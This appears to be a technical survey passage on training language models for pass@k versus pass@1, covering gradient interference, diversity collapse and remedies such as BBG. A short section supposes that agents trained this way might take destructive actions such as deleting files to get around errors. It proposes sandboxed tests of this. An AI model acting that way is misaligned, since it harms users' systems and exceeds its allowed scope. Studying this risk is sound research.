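(gradient of pass@k) · G = average of w(x)·a(x) = (average w)·|G|² + covariance of w and a.

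The covariance is negative if the problems with large weights tend to have low agreement. The other term is never negative, so the two objectives conflict only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. That can happen only if problems with negative agreement get enough of the weight.

Suppose 80% of problems have a success rate of 50% and an agreement of +2, and the other 20% have a success rate of 5% and an agreement of −3. The average agreement is +1, so ordinary training raises pass@1. With k = 2, the two groups have weights of 1.0 and 1.9, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 1.0 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.9 × 3 = +0.46. With k = 3, the weights are 0.75 and 2.71, and the weighted average is −0.42. A small training step to improve pass@k lowers pass@1 for every k from 3 upwards.

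Barakat and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists if all the problems with strongly negative agreement are harder than all the others. The gradients are certain to conflict when k exceeds

1 + ln[(1 − s)A / (s·m)] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − δ)].

Here s is the share of problems whose agreement is −m or lower, and A is an upper limit on the agreement of the rest. The highest success rate among the interfering problems is ε, and the lowest among the rest is δ. The example has s = 0.2, m = 3, A = 2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 2.5.

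As they point out, real problems may not separate so neatly. If the interfering problems are the easy ones, a larger k gives them less weight and brings the two objectives closer. The result also describes only one small step, and both the weights and the agreements change as the model learns.

### How often problems interfere

Barakat and colleagues also measured agreement in two larger models without training them. They kept only MATH problems that a model solved very often or very rarely. For both models, average agreement was positive when all problems counted equally and negative with the pass@k weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones.

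They left out the problems of medium difficulty, which makes this a stress test, as they acknowledge. They also measured gradients only for parameters in the models' final hidden layer. Their training experiment had neither restriction.

Interference also occurs in programming. About 6% of problem pairs interfered negatively for one small coding model, and 23% did for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on another set of problems. But the coding model solved every problem in its five worst pairs at least 69% of the time. Pass@k training gives little weight to problems solved that often, so interference between them can't explain much of the conflict between pass@1 and pass@k.

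### Situations that look identical

The earlier example of a bug in one of two modules can be seen as an extreme case of prompt interference. Inspecting one module more often means inspecting the other less, so the gradients for the two kinds of bug point in exactly opposite directions. When training for pass@2 lowers the probability of inspecting module A from 0.8 to 0.6, pass@2 rises from 72% to 76% and pass@1 falls from 56% to 52%.

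Barakat and colleagues use a similar example, in which two prompts are almost identical but have opposite correct answers. One large training step for pass@10 raises average pass@10 from 83% to 95% but lowers average pass@1 from 48% to 46%.

In the two-prompt example, a model could learn to notice the slight difference between the prompts and answer both correctly. When the bug reports are identical, however, training can't teach the agent where the bug is, so the best policy for two attempts has a lower pass@1. The developer can avoid this loss only by giving the agent more information, for example by letting it run a diagnostic test before it chooses a module. The MATH problems were all different and each had a correct answer, so a more capable model could in principle have avoided the loss there.

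### A lower pass@1 without interference

A model trained for pass@k can also have a lower pass@1 than an ordinarily trained one without having become worse at anything. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model starts with success rate p₀ on a task and the penalty has strength β, the best success rate p after training for pass@k satisfies

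k(1 − p)^(k − 1) = β·ln[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))].

The left side is the familiar pass@k weight, and the right side is the cost of moving a little further from the starting model. The next table solves the equation for one hard and one easy task, with β = 0.5:

| | Before training | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the hard task | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Success rate on the easy task | 70% | 95% | 70% |
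| Average pass@1 | 36% | 51% | 45% |
| Average pass@8 | 54% | 72% | 92% |

The tasks don't interfere with each other here, because the formula treats each one separately. Training for pass@8 improves both averages, but it gives a lower pass@1 than ordinary training because it leaves the easy task almost unchanged.

In this model of training, the success rate on a task never falls below its starting value, so a fall like the one Barakat and colleagues found must come from interference or some other disturbance. A gap between two trained models can arise without such a disturbance, and most of the published evidence consists of gaps of this kind.

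### Measured trade-offs

Walder and Karkhanis compared models trained for pass@1 with models trained for pass@8, using held-out problems and three runs per model:

| Model and task | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@16, trained for pass@1 | pass@16, trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
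| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points but raised pass@16 by more. With only two attempts and a perfect verifier, the models trained for pass@8 were slightly ahead in all four cases.

Small differences in these results may not be reliable. An extra attempt can't raise pass@k by more than the previous attempt did. But for the Llama coding model trained for pass@1, the second attempt adds 0.07 points, and the third and fourth together add 1.77, so the figures must contain some noise or come from different test settings.

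Tang and colleagues found a larger trade-off on competitive programming problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it for pass@8 with a basic policy-gradient method and with PPO, which limits the size of each update. The PPO version shown here also subtracts the group's average credit. Each cell gives the result of ordinary training first:

| Test set and method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
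|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests test, basic | 26.2% → 20.6% | 35.1% → 41.7% | 39.8% → 51.8% |
| CodeContests test, PPO | 24.9% → 22.6% | 34.6% → 45.1% | 41.1% → 56.3% |
| CodeContests validation, PPO | 20.0% → 21.6% | 27.5% → 41.7% | 33.5% → 55.8% |
| TACO easy, basic | 29.9% → 29.6% | 34.5% → 43.2% | 38.2% → 48.9% |
| TACO hard, basic | 8.1% → 7.8% | 9.9% → 14.4% | 11.8% → 18.0% |

The change in pass@1 ranges from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.6. Without error estimates, we can conclude little from changes of a fraction of a point. The gains at 100 attempts are much larger and appear in every row, even though the training assumed only eight attempts.

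In supervised fine-tuning, Ousherovitch and Tewari found that pass@1 fell as the number of attempts assumed in training grew. It was 15.8% after ordinary training and 15.2%, 14.5% and 13.5% after training for 4, 16 and 64 attempts. The model trained for 64 attempts, which had the 7.8-point gain in pass@64 described earlier, still scored lower than the ordinarily trained model when each had four attempts, but higher when each had eight.

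Each pass@1 figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.3-point drop is only about as large as the uncertainty in the difference. The steady decline makes a real effect more plausible, but the gain in pass@64 is much clearer.

Their reinforcement learning experiment showed a different pattern. Ordinary training gave a pass@1 of 8.3% and a pass@32 of 35.8%, while training for pass@16 raised pass@32 to 40.0%. They also report that training for pass@4 raised pass@1 above the base model's.

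The two experiments with protein sequences gave opposite results for single attempts. In the one described earlier, ordinary training got stuck at a moderate reward, and training for the best of eight raised the average reward of a single sequence from 3.2 to 9.8. In the other, the model had to produce a sequence that was as water-repelling as a given input was water-attracting. There, training for the best of eight lowered the average reward of a single sequence from 7.3 to 5.7 but raised the best of four from 8.0 to 9.0. Training for several attempts can therefore help a single attempt when ordinary training would get stuck on a mediocre solution.

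### Gaining at k without losing at one

Walder and Karkhanis tested the effect of lowering k during training by training a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. They report that the final model beat an ordinarily trained one on pass@k for every larger k they tested, without sacrificing pass@1. They attribute this to the model first exploring and then making its solutions more reliable. The weights fit this explanation, since switching to k = 1 restores the training signal on problems the model already solves fairly often.

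The trade-off can disappear when tasks are so hard that ordinary training stalls. Walder and Karkhanis trained the same two models on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. These puzzles were still hard for models of this size. In a single attempt, Gemma solved 2% of the test puzzles after ordinary training and 27% after training for pass@8. Llama solved 3% and 30%, respectively.

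During training, Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with the ordinary objective and 84% with the pass@8 objective. Once the model finds a solution, training can make that solution more likely, which also raises pass@1. Pass@1 also depended on the quality of the gradient estimate, and Gemma reached only 6% with Tang and colleagues' noisier method.

Another option is to keep pass@1 as the objective and change how training treats rare successes. Training often uses *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change an attempt's probability. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* that a uniform limit holds back rare correct attempts too much, because they have the largest advantages and reach the limit soonest. Their method gives these attempts a higher limit.

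On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a small model trained with the method had a pass@1 of 44.0% and a pass@16 of 76.7%, compared with 41.3% and 73.3% under ordinary clipping. A method that instead gave hard problems more weight had a pass@1 of 40.2% and a pass@16 of 73.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain in pass@16 is one problem.

Barakat and colleagues suggest more direct remedies for interference. The developer could cap the pass@k weights, reduce them on problems with negative agreement, or remove the part of each update that would lower pass@1. They leave it to future work to test whether these remedies preserve the pass@k gains.

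### Confidence and variety

Training for several attempts leaves a model less certain of its answers than ordinary training does. In supervised training with k = 64, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets less than 1% of the usual training signal, so the model's success rate on it hardly rises further. Walder and Karkhanis found that *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible outputs, stayed higher with a larger k.

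More randomness alone doesn't produce the same benefit. Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary training objective lowered Gemma's pass@1 on mathematics to 20.9%, almost as much as training for pass@8 did, but raised pass@16 only to 44.0%, compared with 48.4% for pass@8 training. The entropy bonus rewards any variation, while pass@k training favours variation that solves problems the model usually fails.

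Part of the remaining variety may come from the model changing less during training. Many attempts receive no credit under Tang and colleagues' rule, so the model moves away from its starting point more slowly. But when they compared models on MATH at the same distance from the starting model, training for pass@k still gave the higher pass@k, so slower change can't be the whole explanation.

Higher entropy also doesn't mean the attempts use different methods, because a model can word one argument in many ways. According to Matrenok and colleagues, adding randomness to individual tokens rarely produces different reasoning strategies. The protein experiments give more direct evidence of variety, since training for the best of several attempts widened the range of a measurable property, how strongly the sequences repel water. For mathematics and code, a higher pass@k means the attempts together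 solve more problems, but it doesn't measure how many different approaches they try.

### Does it make agents take more risks?

The experiments in this section used mathematics problems, programming exercises, puzzles and protein sequences. A failed attempt at any of these does no damage, so we can't infer from the results whether training for pass@k makes an agent more likely to take dangerous actions, such as deleting files to get around an error.

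Pass@k training gives some reason for concern. In Walder and Karkhanis's toy problem, the best policy for eight attempts overshot the limit far more often than the best policy for one. Pass@k also scores all failures the same, whether an attempt destroys a database or gives up. But a model that fails more often doesn't necessarily do more harm when it fails. If pass@k training keeps a model closer to its starting point, as Tang and colleagues found, it may even preserve some of the model's existing caution.

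Researchers could test this by training one copy of a coding agent for pass@1 and another for pass@8, both in isolated environments, and counting the destructive actions in all their attempts. They could then train a third copy for pass@8 with a penalty for side effects in every attempt, not just the best one in each group.

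## Does ordinary training make repeated attempts less useful?

Ordinary training, which aims to raise pass@1, can lower pass@k. In the earlier example, a model looks for a bug in one of two modules. If it inspects module A with probability 0.6, a single attempt succeeds 52% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training pushes the model towards always inspecting A. Once it does, the success rate is 60% whether it makes one attempt or ten.

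### Trained models and their starting points

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this effect in real models. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, called *base models*. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks included six mathematics benchmarks, programming problems and mathematics questions with images.

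The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with more attempts and then moved ahead, usually after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

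| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 on the test problems and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Training doesn't always lower pass@256, though. Three of the six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared on these problems had a pass@256 slightly above the base model's, the best at 69.7%.

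Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model's existing solutions more likely but doesn't teach it new ones. On the AIME 2024 competition, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model could solve, and solved one that the base model couldn't.

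They also found that the base model was likely to produce the trained model's solutions itself, but they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

The loss of randomness explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

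### Training on problems that are already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 full passes, or *epochs*, with eight attempts per problem each time. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

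Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. More training on these problems can barely raise pass@256, because even one success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts almost never all fail.

However, one success doesn't prove that. A problem with a 0.5% success rate produces a success in 4% of groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

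When a problem is solved, making its solutions more alike can't lower its pass@k. The harm to pass@k must come from the interference that Barakat and colleagues measured, with training on easy problems now hurting performance on hard ones.

To test their account, the researchers trained copies of the model, each only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. The copy trained only on problems with no successes had a higher pass@256 than the base model on two difficult benchmarks. Copies trained on problems with more successes tended to do worse.

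Group-based training normally teaches a model nothing when all eight attempts at a problem fail, so the researchers in this experiment gave failures a negative score even then. The first copy therefore learned only from mistakes, while a copy trained on problems with eight successes learned only from correct answers. The difference between the copies could come from the kind of feedback instead of the kind of problem.

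Their remedy, *Bayesian Boundary Gating* (BBG), gives each problem the average pass@k weight over all the success rates that could have produced its result, treating every rate as equally likely beforehand. With eight attempts and k = 16, the weight is 6.0 after no successes, 2.1 after one, 0.7 after two and 0.2 after three. Problems with four or more successes get no training. BBG also gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. The table compares it with the base model and with GRPO, the ordinary group-based method:

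| Attempts | MATH-500: base | MATH-500: GRPO | MATH-500: BBG | AIME 2025: base | AIME 2025: GRPO | AIME 2025: BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 89.4% | 20.9% | 22.6% | 26.2% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

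The base model overtakes GRPO by the eighth attempt on MATH-500 and by the sixteenth on AIME 2025, much sooner than in most of Yue and colleagues' comparisons. BBG's pass@1 is one or two points lower than GRPO's, but BBG stays ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Each method had only one training run. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, so BBG's 10-point lead over the base model at 256 attempts amounts to three problems.

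Stopping training early is a simpler remedy, but it also has a drawback. With a related method, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on olympiad problems from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%.

### Rare solutions that training never sees

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls higher pass@1 with lower pass@k *pass@k inversion*. Zhou measures lost coverage as the trained model's pass@256 minus the base model's, and looks for the loss in *boundary problems*, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts and where many attempts help most.

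When a model rarely solves a problem, a group of eight attempts often contains no success. Ordinary training then gets no signal from that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. The model can lose its rare solution before training reinforces it.

Zhou illustrates the result with an extreme model of training. If a problem's success rate starts above some threshold, it goes to 100%, and otherwise it goes to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and consider one problem with a success rate of 30% and another with a rate of 1%:

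| | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem that starts at 30% | +70 points | Almost 0 |
| Problem that starts at 1% | −1 point | −92 points |

Even if problems of the first kind are far more common, the losses dominate when the number of attempts is large.

Zhou's remedy has the base model attempt each training problem eight times. If every attempt fails, it replaces the usual training on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Over three training runs on competition problems, Zhou reports an average pass@1 of 29.0% and pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for GRPO and 10.2% and 69.1% for the base model. GRPO's pass@256 was therefore less than one point below the base model's, and on the easier MATH500 GRPO did not fall below the base model.

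These results need independent confirmation. The pass@1 and pass@256 figures for the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on both benchmarks, although Zhou describes different training settings and says the figures are direct measurements. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems overall, without explaining how both can be true. Yue and colleagues also found that applying a penalty for moving away from the base model to every problem made pass@128 much lower. Zhou's explanation is plausible even if these figures are unreliable, because it follows from the fact that small groups seldom contain a rare success.

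### A test with images

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning to follow prompts more accurately. On 398 new prompts, the trained model produced a correct image on the first try 68.0% of the time, and the base model did so 41.2% of the time. When a perfect selector picked the best image, the base model needed about 7.5 images per prompt to match the trained model's accuracy with one.

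That average combines prompts with very different results. For prompts that didn't specify a position, people found a correct image among the base model's first three about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts that did, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the base model 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

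The trained model's lead over the base model shrank from 26.8 points with one image to 11.8 with 32, but the base model never overtook it. With up to 128 images for each hard prompt, the trained model alone solved 20 prompts and the base model alone solved 3. The base model's figure was 5 after the labellers agreed on written rules for reading colours and counts. Bhatnagar then used the base model to make 1,024 images for each of the 20 prompts that only the trained model had solved, and it solved 10 of them.

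So reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a loss at large k. Here, training mostly made rare successes common, and for some prompts it may have done more. The test prompts followed the same templates as the training prompts, which may have favoured the trained model.

### New abilities, rare abilities or lucky guesses?

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its average falls, because the average combines gains and losses. The overtraining study counted the two separately on 976 test problems. The fully trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had missed in 256 attempts, but failed to solve 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved.

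Some of these changes are noise. A problem that the model solves once in several hundred attempts can easily go unsolved in one batch and be solved in the next. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be equally common on average, so the large excess of losses is convincing evidence that training caused some of them.

The gains are less certain than the losses. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct attempts after training, while 32 of the lost problems had at least five before it. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, five successes all fall in the second batch about 3% of the time, so a few such cases among hundreds of problems could occur by chance.

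Other training designs may produce clearer gains. Bhatnagar cites *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that longer training can help a model solve new problems. This seems to conflict with the overtraining result, but making 20 passes through one set of problems is different from training for a long time on new ones.

Jia and colleagues found that pass@256 on AIME 2024 fell after about 1,000 steps in models trained with uniform clipping, while their method, which lets rare correct attempts change the model more, preserved it better. The loss therefore depends partly on the training method, though preserving solutions the model could already find doesn't show that training added new ones.

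Another objection is that the base model's lead at large k may come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The base model would also benefit more from luck, because its answers vary more. Dragoi and colleagues criticise pass@k for the same reason.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a filtered set of AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model's lead also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore probably explain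 some of the lead, but not all of it.

The best way to distinguish a new ability from a rare one is Bhatnagar's method of giving the base model many more attempts at the problems that only the trained model solved. After 256 failures, the base model's success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and after 1,024 failures about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). No number of failures proves that the rate is zero. A language-model version of this test should use formal proofs or thoroughly tested code, where guessing almost never works, and repeat the training several times.

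### Choosing a model to run many times

The best model for one attempt may not be the best for many. Among the three models in the table of BBG results, GRPO is the best choice for one attempt, and BBG is the best choice for eight attempts with a reliable verifier. Without BBG, the untrained model would be a better choice than GRPO for eight attempts on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2025.

The selector can reverse this choice. For 75.6% of Bhatnagar's prompts, at least one of 16 images from the base model was correct, compared with 68.0% for a single image from the trained model. But when an off-the-shelf vision-language model picked one of the 16, the base model's result fell to 58.8%. These figures count an image as correct only if two automatic judges accept it, and the size of the gap between the picked images and the single trained ones depended on the judge. In two checks, people found the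 picked images worse by 5.5 and 6.5 points. The judge based on object detection gave a larger gap, while the one based on a vision-language model gave almost none. Generating the 16 images also took about 16 times as much computation.

A developer should therefore compare models on her own tasks, with the number of attempts and the selector she will use. If she trains the model herself, she should also test earlier saved versions, because the version with the highest pass@1 may no longer find some solutions that an earlier version would find in a larger batch of attempts.
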